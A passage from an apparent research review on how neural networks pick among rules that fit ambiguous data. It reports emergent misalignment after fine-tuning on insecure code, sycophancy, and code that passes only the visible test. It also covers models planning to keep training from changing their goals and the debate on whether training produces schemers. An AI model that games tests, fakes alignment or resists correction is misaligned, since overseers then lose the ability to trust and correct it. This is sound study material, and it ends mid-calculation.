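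*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt, using examples that fit two rules. A typical prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could stand for sentiment or subject, so the model's label for a positive restaurant review would show which rule it had picked up. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions.

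In general, both versions strongly preferred sentiment to the review's subject, its length, or whether it ended with an exclamation mark. The preference for sentiment over the exclamation mark is hard to explain if easy features are simply those with short rules. Checking one character is about as simple as a rule can be, whereas sentiment depends on the meaning of many words.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues is compatible with this result if the number of bits needed to describe a rule depends on what the learner can already compute. Suppose that a pretrained model can already compute 1,000 features of a review. Specifying one of them takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), whether it is the sentiment or the final character. An untrained network would first have to build the sentiment feature. Pretraining can thus remove most of the description length that made a feature difficult,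 so that the model chooses among features that all take few bits to specify. This is only an illustration, since no one has counted these features, but it fits the finding that RoBERTa could use grammar well before it preferred to.

The two versions of GPT-3 differed on other tasks. In one task, the labels could be predicted either from whether the first of two sentences implied the second or from whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction. When these two rules gave different answers, davinci followed the type of text 87.9 per cent of the time and text-davinci-002 only 28.7 per cent. Both versions received the same kind of prompt, so the difference must come from earlier training. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks, though the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

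They then tried to make the models follow the less usual rule. The table gives the percentage of conflict examples in the sentence-pair task on which text-davinci-002 followed the rule named on the left. A model with no preference would score 50.

| Intended rule | Original prompt | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Half the examples unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
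| Length of the second sentence | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Overlap in wording | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that described the type of text worked very well. Doing the same for length and overlap failed, and a plain instruction mostly failed too. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning are hard to bring out with any of these methods.

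The most surprising result is in the last column, where half of the 16 examples in the prompt contradicted the usual rule and only the intended rule fitted them all. In training, such examples would keep the loss high until the weights changed, but a prompt leaves the weights as they are. The model followed the overlap rule in barely half of the test cases. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a familiar task, instead of working out a new one from the examples. If so, a preference in a prompt reflects which tasks were familiar from earlier training, and may be a poor guide to what the same model would learn from fine-tuning.

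### Narrow and general misalignment

A similar puzzle arises in fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people in answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

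At least two rules fit the training data. Each example pairs a request for code with an insecure reply, so "write insecure code when someone asks for code" explains them all, and "do harm, whatever the request" explains them equally well. Any question on another subject is a conflict test. The experts were surprised because, like someone who meant "thneeb" to name a shape, they took the narrow rule for granted, although the labels did not favour it over the broader one.

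Turner and colleagues built more data sets of narrowly harmful examples to study the effect. One of these, which other groups have since used, contains risky financial advice. Models do not always learn the general rule, however. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The speaker ended the friendship in the completion from the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code, but threatened the other person with a gun in the one from the copy trained on insecure code.

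Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more affected overall (a correlation of 0.67). Two seeds per model is few, given how much seeds can matter, but smaller models clearly did not usually learn the general rule.

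Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model several times during training. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, the model had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it became detectable at step 8 of 40. This suggests that models learn the narrow behaviour first and the general behaviour later, if training continues. Some misalignment could have been present earlier but too small to reach statistical significance.

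Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the risky financial advice many times, raising and lowering the step size in different patterns, in the hope that some runs would end up with a different rule. For every pair of runs they asked whether one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest such advantage:

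max (S_A − S_B), over pairs of runs with loss_A < loss_B,

where S is a run's alignment score. If some runs had found a narrow solution, this number should stay large. It shrank steadily as the researchers evaluated the models on more questions, which suggests that most of it was noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

One paper finds a stage at which models have the skill without the misalignment, and the other finds that the two go together, but the papers measured different things. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time it should has little left to gain on the task, but its loss can still fall as it grows more confident in each word. The data differ too. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical answers, whose content is closer to the questions in their tests, the skill and the side effects were harder to separate.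 The search by Zhang and colleagues was also limited. Changing the step size is a mild intervention, and the training objective did not penalise changes to the model's other answers.

### Why the general rule can be cheap

A model can become broadly misaligned through a very small change to its weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters by altering just nine of its layers, using the simplest possible kind of adapter. Such an adapter replaces a matrix of weights W with

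W + b aᵀ,

where a and b are single lists of numbers. For an input x, the output changes by b(aᵀx). The direction of the change is always b, and only its size depends on the input.

For a narrow rule, aᵀx has to be large for requests like those in the training data and close to zero for everything else. Gradient descent does not push aᵀx towards zero for other questions, because they do not appear in the loss. In the simplest case, a starts at zero and training can only build it from the activations of the training examples. If a new question's activations are at right angles to all of these, its answer does not change. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a, and the same length as those of a typical training request that lines up with a, the change is 60 per cent as large as for that request.

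Zhang and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they compared the activations that prompts produced before and after fine-tuning. The activations for unrelated questions had shifted in directions similar to those for the training prompts. At the last word of the prompt, the shifts were more alike for questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned the model's answers to different questions were afterwards.

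This leaves much of the variation unexplained, and some of the damage may not come from a rule about harm. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made the models more misaligned, but the most upvoted ones also caused some broad misalignment. Helpful chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to do harm, so part of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment used the secure-code copies to subtract this kind of loss, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were still misaligned after the subtraction.

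Small networks learned colour easily because every red pixel pushed the weights the same way. In a pretrained model, two requests that share no words can also push the weights the same way, because the model already represents them similarly. Fine-tuning that changes how the model answers requests for code may therefore also change how it answers questions about friendship, depending partly on similarities it learned during pretraining.

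## 2022 to 2026: training methods that change which rule is learned

The most direct way to stop a network from relying on colour is to add counterexamples, such as the red squares labelled as non-thneebs. But a network can sometimes fit these exceptions while still relying on colour. Researchers have also tried several other ways to get networks to learn the intended rule.

### Memorising the exceptions

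Suppose a training set contains 10,000 pictures with two possible labels. Shape always gives the right label, and colour gives the right label in all but 500 pictures (5 per cent). A network that relies on colour could remove its errors by learning shape, or it could keep using colour and memorise the 500 exceptions from incidental details, such as a stray pixel in a corner. Its training accuracy is perfect either way, but a network that has memorised the exceptions will still use colour to label new pictures.

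Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large networks tend to memorise. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair. Only about 1 per cent of the CelebA pictures show blond men, so a network can do well by treating men as not blond. They measured worst-group error, the error rate on whichever combination of label and unwanted feature the network handles worst.

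To give rare combinations more weight, the researchers multiplied the loss on each picture by 1/p, where p is the share of training pictures with the same combination. In the invented example, each exception would count 19 times as much as an ordinary picture. This worked only for small networks. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent. The widest networks classified every training picture correctly, including the blond men, but had a worst-group error above 60 per cent on new pictures.

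The extra weight stops mattering once a network can fit every example. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, training then converges to the maximum-margin solution, which is the same with or without the weights. They suggest that training favours whichever solution memorises the fewest examples. In their model, each memorised example makes the weights larger, so that

(size of weights)² ≤ a + b × (number of exceptions), for the best model that uses the unwanted feature, and

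(size of weights)² ≥ c × (number of all examples), for any model that uses the intended one,

where a, b and c don't depend on the number of examples. The second line grows with the whole data set because the intended feature in this model is noisy, and a network that relies on it has to memorise all the examples in which the noise misleads it. If exceptions are rare enough, using the unwanted feature requires smaller weights.

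This account doesn't fully cover the invented example, where shape is never wrong and a shape rule requires no memorising. In a similar case, Shah and colleagues' networks still relied on the easier feature. So both the number of exceptions and how hard a feature is to learn must matter.

Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. In the invented example, this would mean keeping the 500 exceptions and only 500 of the ordinary pictures, so that guessing by colour is right half of the time and therefore useless. Sagawa and colleagues did this with CelebA, keeping 3.4 per cent of the training pictures, and a large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. Its average error was 11.1 per cent, about the same as the small network's when trained with extra weights on all the data.

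The number of exceptions a network needs varies widely between tasks. RoBERTa-base adopted a grammatical rule after 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied the share of exceptions for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to tell water birds from land birds. The table gives its accuracy on the worst group.

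| Training pictures with the "wrong" background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |

Here 5 per cent helped a lot but still left a large gap. Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score may also favour one that follows the unwanted rule, because relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on new data of the same kind as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this for regression.

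All these remedies require the experimenter to know what the unwanted feature is. Reweighting and discarding also require someone to record that feature for every training picture, but collecting new conflict pictures does not.

### Retraining the last layer

The last column of the table is surprising. Even the network that had never seen a water bird on land could classify the birds well once the background was gone. It evidently had the information it needed about the bird, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, to a good approximation,

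output for the whole picture ≈ output for the background + output for the bird.

In a hypothetical example, the background adds 4 towards "land bird" and the bird adds 2 towards "water bird", so the network answers "land bird". Reducing the weight on the background would correct the answer without teaching the network anything new about birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep every layer of a trained network except the last, which they replace. They train the new layer on a small set of examples in which the unwanted feature no longer predicts the label. This layer works like Hermann and Lampinen's linear decoders, except that its output is now the network's answer. The first two data sets in the table contain pictures and the other two contain text.

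| Data set | Unwanted feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mentions of particular social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

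These worst-group results roughly match those of the best earlier method, which needs the unwanted feature recorded for the whole training set. The small balanced set should contain examples the network has not trained on, because reusing training examples gave clearly worse results. This would make sense if the network had memorised the exceptions, since a new last layer could then classify them correctly from the memorised details.

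The bird results are weak evidence about how networks learn from ambiguous data alone, because ImageNet contains many birds and the network could recognise them before it saw Waterbirds. A better test used networks without pretraining and stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the data set. When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0 per cent on the worst group.

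A linear decoder could still identify the bottom digit or item of clothing from the last convolutional layer with high accuracy. An untrained network would also contain some of this information, but Kirichenko and colleagues compared the networks with a further baseline and concluded that they had learned something substantial about the bottom half. With cars and trucks, the decoder did well only if some training pictures broke the link between the halves, and 1 per cent was enough.

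A feature with no visible effect on a network's answers may still be easy to recover from its activations, though not always. This qualifies the theory of gradient starvation, because in these networks the harder feature was often available to the last layer, which gave it too little weight.

Retraining the last layer has less effect on the texture preference of networks trained on ImageNet. Retraining it on stylised photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on them gives 81.4 per cent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

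The experimenter still has to know the unwanted feature, but needs to record it only for the small balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later version by Qiu and others that avoids even this by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network has a high loss. This works if the held-out data include exceptions, but a perfectly ambiguous collection has none.

### Training several rules at once

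Unlabelled pictures can help when every labelled one is ambiguous. Suppose the labelled data contain only red circles and green squares, but the programmer also has unlabelled red squares and green circles. The programmer can use these to check whether two networks are following different rules, but not to find out which rule is right.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first network in the usual way and then a second one that has to disagree with it on the unlabelled pictures. They call the method D-BAT. With two classes, 0 and 1, the second network minimises

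(loss on the labelled pictures) + α × (sum of A over the unlabelled pictures),

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each class, and α sets the importance of disagreement. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, A is about 1.71. If the second network gives it 0.1 instead, A falls to about 0.20.

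In the example, only the shape rule fits the labelled data and disagrees with the colour rule on both red squares and green circles, so a second network that does both must follow shape. Pagliardini and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two binary features that predict the label equally well. They then tested D-BAT on coloured digits, where every 1 was pink, every 5 was orange and so on. On digits with random colours, ordinary training gave 12.3 per cent accuracy, close to chance for ten digits. The better of the two D-BAT networks reached 90.2 per cent.

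Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that disagreement does not guarantee that two networks use different features. One could simply reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled pictures. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the answers statistically independent. It trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Each head has to fit the labelled data, and a further term in the loss penalises the mutual information between any two heads' answers a and b on the unlabelled pictures:

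I = Σ p(a, b) log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

If red circles, red squares, green circles and green squares are equally common among the unlabelled pictures, a colour head and a shape head are independent, and their mutual information, I, is zero. If one head's predictions are always the opposite of another's, I reaches its maximum for two classes, log 2, or about 0.69.

Once the heads have separated, a person labels a few of the pictures on which they differ most and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues removed every exception from Waterbirds and trained DivDis with two heads. It reached 82.4 per cent on the worst group, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. With 4 labelled pictures from the new distribution, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128, one of which was last-layer retraining. However, DivDis had also seen a set of unlabelled pictures with unusual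 backgrounds, which the other methods had not, so the methods differed in more than the number of labels.

How well each method works depends heavily on the unlabelled data. If it contains only red squares and green circles, colour and shape always give opposite answers. That is ideal for D-BAT, but it maximises the mutual information between a colour head and a shape head. DivDis minimises mutual information, so it would push the heads away from this combination, which is the one the programmer wants. An equal mixture of all four kinds causes trouble for D-BAT instead, because D-BAT also rewards disagreement on red circles, where the labels require the networks to agree. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that each method works best with a particular kind of unlabelled data and can do much worse with others.

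Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way their method can fail. If the unlabelled pictures look obviously different from the labelled ones, the second network can learn to tell the two sets apart, then go by colour on the labelled pictures and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. The method also gained much less on stacked digits and vehicles when the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Accuracy was then 58.0 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when the unlabelled pictures came from the test distribution. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

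With more classes, many unintended rules also disagree with the colour rule. In the grid of three colours and three shapes, a rule that disagrees with colour on all six unseen cells can give either of the two other labels in each, so there are 2^6 = 64 such rules. One is the shape rule, and another is the arithmetic rule that never matches either feature. D-BAT found the digits' shapes anyway, presumably because shape was the next easiest thing to learn. Benoit and colleagues conclude that diversity alone is not enough for good generalisation, and that training more predictors does not solve these problems in practice.

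Neither method requires the experimenter to name the unwanted feature beforehand. But the unlabelled data must include examples where that feature and the intended one indicate different answers, and someone has to recognise the right answer when the predictors differ. Lee and colleagues show that a person can sometimes choose between the heads without new labels, by looking at which part of a picture affects each one. In the pictures of digits and vehicles, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

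### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In language models, the training prompt can also affect which rule is learned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. To keep only the capitals, the researchers trained it again on the same answers with an added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

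This task differs somewhat from the thneebs because a model can learn both habits at once, and the ambiguity is about when each one applies. Without an instruction to answer in Spanish, the examples suggest that the model should do so anyway. Adding the instruction makes the examples also fit the rule "answer in Spanish when told to", so a model that already follows instructions has little left to learn about when to use Spanish.

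Tan and colleagues' explanation is roughly that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The remaining error on that word falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the update is smaller. This is similar to gradient starvation, because the prompt removes error that would otherwise drive the learning of Spanish.

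To test this, the researchers first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capitals after "You are Alice." They then used these two sentences as the added instructions. The Bob sentence worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although it does not mention language. The Alice sentence had a weaker effect, which they could not explain.

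The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompts for insecure code included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A similar instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues think this also explains why, in earlier work, training on insecure code caused less misalignment when the requests said the code was for teaching.

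In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the idea independently and tested it on tasks closer to the colour-and-shape problem. In one task, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Naming the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, was much less effective.

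In another task, a user proposed a solution to an arithmetic problem, and the model learned to praise the user and confirm the answer. The user was always right in training, so "agree when the user is right" and "always agree" fitted the data equally well. Training with the added instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit, so the method can depend heavily on wording.

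Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best produced an unwanted behaviour before training were usually the best at reducing it when added during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This supports the explanation by Tan and colleagues, but a fifth case does not fit easily. In that case, the researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test and failed on other inputs. None of the instructions made the model write such programs before this training, yet adding them during training still reduced the behaviour. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, but it may have learned to early in fine-tuning, after which the instructions could take effect.

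Inoculation requires the experimenter to anticipate the unwanted behaviour and describe it in words, though the description can sometimes be general. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be misaligned only when a particular string appeared in the user's message. They largely prevented this with an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" but did not identify the token or the examples that contained it. Wichers and colleagues warn that the protection may weaken with longer training, and that in two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

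### Acting on the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's activations during training instead of its prompts. If a direction v of length 1 represents the unwanted concept, one can remove it from a list of activations h by calculating

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

With that component missing, a rule that depends on it cannot reduce the loss, so the model has to learn a different one. Tan and colleagues mention the method as an alternative to inoculation, one that needs access to the model's internals. It needs no new examples, but the experimenter has to find the direction and recognise what it represents. It also removes only one direction, so a model that represents the concept in several could still use the others.

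### Inoculated models under other prompts

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues noticed that a system prompt about writing code could bring back misaligned answers from models inoculated during training on insecure code, even though the prompt did not ask for such answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and inoculated with the same "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, some of them harmless.

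Adding the instruction to every training example creates a new ambiguity. The examples fit the rule "be malicious when told to be", but also "be malicious when the system prompt sets a role" and "be malicious when the prompt resembles the ones in training". A test without a system prompt cannot distinguish these rules, because all three predict harmless answers. To find out which rule a model has learned, an experimenter needs conflict tests with other prompts, including harmless ones that set a role or mention code.

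## 2021 to 2026: what has been inferred about the goals of advanced AI

Cotra noted that a set of red thneebs fits both a colour rule and a shape rule, and argued that good behaviour in training could likewise fit several motives, some of them dangerous. Researchers have debated this step from rules to motives ever since, and much of the disagreement is about what makes a goal easy for training to find.

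### From thneebs to motives

Cotra compares people who train a powerful model by rewarding behaviour they approve of to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child judges applicants only by interviews and work trials, and three kinds of applicant could do well in them: Saints, who sincerely want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who want the job for purposes of their own.

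The argument then follows the thneeb example. Several motives would earn high approval in training. Gradient descent finds whichever is easiest to find, and then little error remains to push the model towards another. The easiest motive may not be the intended one, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which motive the model has.

Cotra's example of a Schemer is a model that learns to design drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model becomes motivated to understand those subjects. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is in training and that people would change this motive if they noticed it, so it behaves like a Saint until nobody can correct it. She simply supposes that this motive is easier to find than a desire for approval, just as colour is easier to find than shape.

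Cotra does not say which motive is easiest to find. In her account, optimists expect it to be honest helpfulness, which would make the Saint like the network that recognises red. Pessimists expect the Schemer to be easy to find and the Saint to be hard to find, like the network that recognises shape. Many optimists also doubt that models will have long-term goals at all. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that her estimate of the risk of extinction from AI had fallen from its peak. She gave two reasons, neither of them about which motive is easy to find: the public and academic researchers were taking the problem more seriously than she had expected, and she had come to see more promising options for research.

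The thneebs are a poor analogy for the Sycophant. People sometimes approve of things that only look good, such as a financial adviser's Ponzi scheme with excellent apparent returns. In those cases a Sycophant earns more approval than a Saint, so the feedback explains the result without any inductive bias. Better feedback would help there, whereas the thneeb labels are all correct already.

### Correct rewards and unintended goals

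*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) focuses on cases where the feedback is correct. (Rohin Shah is not the Shah whose team studied slab features.) In one case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

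Their simplest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns a customer's taste in flights by searching for weights that explain her past choices, with

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In both training examples she chose the only non-stop flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict those choices equally well, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Suppose she is next offered two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 8. Her true scores are −4 and −11, but the assistant calculates 4 and 10 and books the night flight.

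The assistant has an explicit goal, whereas an image classifier only gives labels. Shah, Varma and colleagues use a definition that covers both, in which a model has a goal if its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a particular task well. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model could also have done the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning. The X-ray network that recognised hospitals is one of their examples. A network that sorts thneebs by colour would also qualify if it could quickly learn to sort them by shape, but the transformers that could not learn grey rectangles would not.

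A Schemer needs much more than a goal in this broad sense. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann use a stricter definition, under which a model has a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. A colour classifier makes no such predictions. Ngo and colleagues leave open how much existing models plan in this way, but expect planning to become more common. The 2025 version of their paper cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude models planned to keep training from changing their goals. The experiment is evidence that a model can carry out the last step of Cotra's story, but not that training tends to produce the motive in the first step.

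### Which goals the training data favour

The colour-and-shape experiments strongly support Cotra's first step, because networks with perfect training accuracy followed unintended rules. They also support the idea that small networks tend to learn the easier feature. But the experiments did not compare motives, and pretraining can change which feature is easy. Large vision-language models moderately preferred shape, for example, and only some language models generalised from insecure code to broader misbehaviour. The fact that colour is easy for a small untrained network to learn is therefore no reason to expect either scheming or helpfulness to be easy for a large pretrained one.

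Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect models to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward in training, other things being equal. Unintended goals may correlate with reward because people reward the wrong things, because the goals concern the reward mechanism itself, such as maximising the recorded score, or by accident. More varied training would remove many accidental correlations, but acquiring resources helps with so many tasks that its correlation with reward could survive.

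They also expect simpler goals to have an advantage, and suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler. For example, "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions in English", and InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. The broader rule was more useful in this case, but a preference for broad goals could help or harm, depending on which goal the model broadens.

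Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot predict whether a system will learn the intended goal or another one, only that both are possible. They designed many of their examples to produce an unintended goal, so the examples also show little about how often this happens.

### Counting the goals of schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that a model is a schemer if it is goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation and trained by the standard methods of the time.

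One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. Suppose that a model earns reward by collecting gold coins. If it isn't a schemer, it has to want gold coins, reward, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these long-term goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with not scheming.

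Carlsmith doubts that the number of schemer-like goals alone makes a schemer the likely result. A neighbourhood may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will probably still eat Mexican. Selection can also overcome very long odds. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, that scheming deserves to be taken seriously because so many goals would lead to it and nobody has a strong reason to rule it out.

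Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They take the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10^8 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which leaves

19,999^(10^8 − 992)

functions that fit the training problems. Nearly all of them give wrong answers to nearly all other problems, but trained networks do generalise to new ones. Networks that fail to generalise do exist. Other researchers have produced some by rewarding networks for bad answers on held-out data, but ordinary training avoids them.

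This is a convincing objection to treating every function as equally likely. The three-colour grid supports the same objection, since the colour rule is only one of 729 that fit. But the new addition problems resemble the training problems, so, like new red thneebs, they are not a conflict test. Belrose and Pope's conclusion that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise as people want goes further than the conflict tests justify.

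They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

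The colour rule's share also depends on whether we count rules or weight settings. With two colours and two shapes, it is one of four rules that fit the training data, or 25 per cent, but in the earlier linear model it accounts for about 80 per cent of the weight settings that fit.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still allows that a count of possible goals is some evidence, though weaker the further the space being counted is from the real training process. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space, unless someone had built in a preference for them. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Whether training can favour friendly goals as strongly is a factual question about training that counting goals cannot answer.

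### Goals as parts and goals as patterns

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals exist in a model as separate things that can be counted. Counting goals makes most sense if a network contains a general planner and a slot that could hold any goal. They argue that training a whole network for its task usually works better than keeping these parts separate, and they regard a goal as a convenient description of behaviour.

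They discuss a puzzle about frogs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the small black dots around a frog are usually flies, does the frog aim at flies or at black dots? They think the question need not have a precise answer, because evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. However, a frog surrounded by black pellets will either snap at them or not. Even if goals are only patterns of behaviour, the training data may not determine how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations. The thneeb problem therefore arises even if networks have no goal slot, although the strict counting argument may depend on one.

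### How much a simpler goal saves

Some of those who replied to Belrose and Pope agreed that counting functions is a mistake, and proposed counting programs or weight settings instead. In a discussion below the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are then two sides of the same argument. If a description has room for n bits and a goal needs only k of them, the other bits can take any values, so

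number of descriptions with that goal = 2^(n − k).

A goal that takes one bit less to describe has twice as many descriptions. This applies the volume explanation to goals, so finding which goals are common means finding which are simple.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". A network's algorithm can be simple because it would be a short program if rewritten in ordinary code, or because the network uses few parameters for it. He warns against a third usage, in which calling a goal simple just means that it is likely. Belrose and Pope object to this usage too, because simplicity then cannot explain why a goal is likely.

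Evan Hubinger, who retold the thneeb example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, has argued that schemers have an advantage because training can give them whichever long-term goal is simplest. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks the saving is tiny. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about

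0.01 × 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters,

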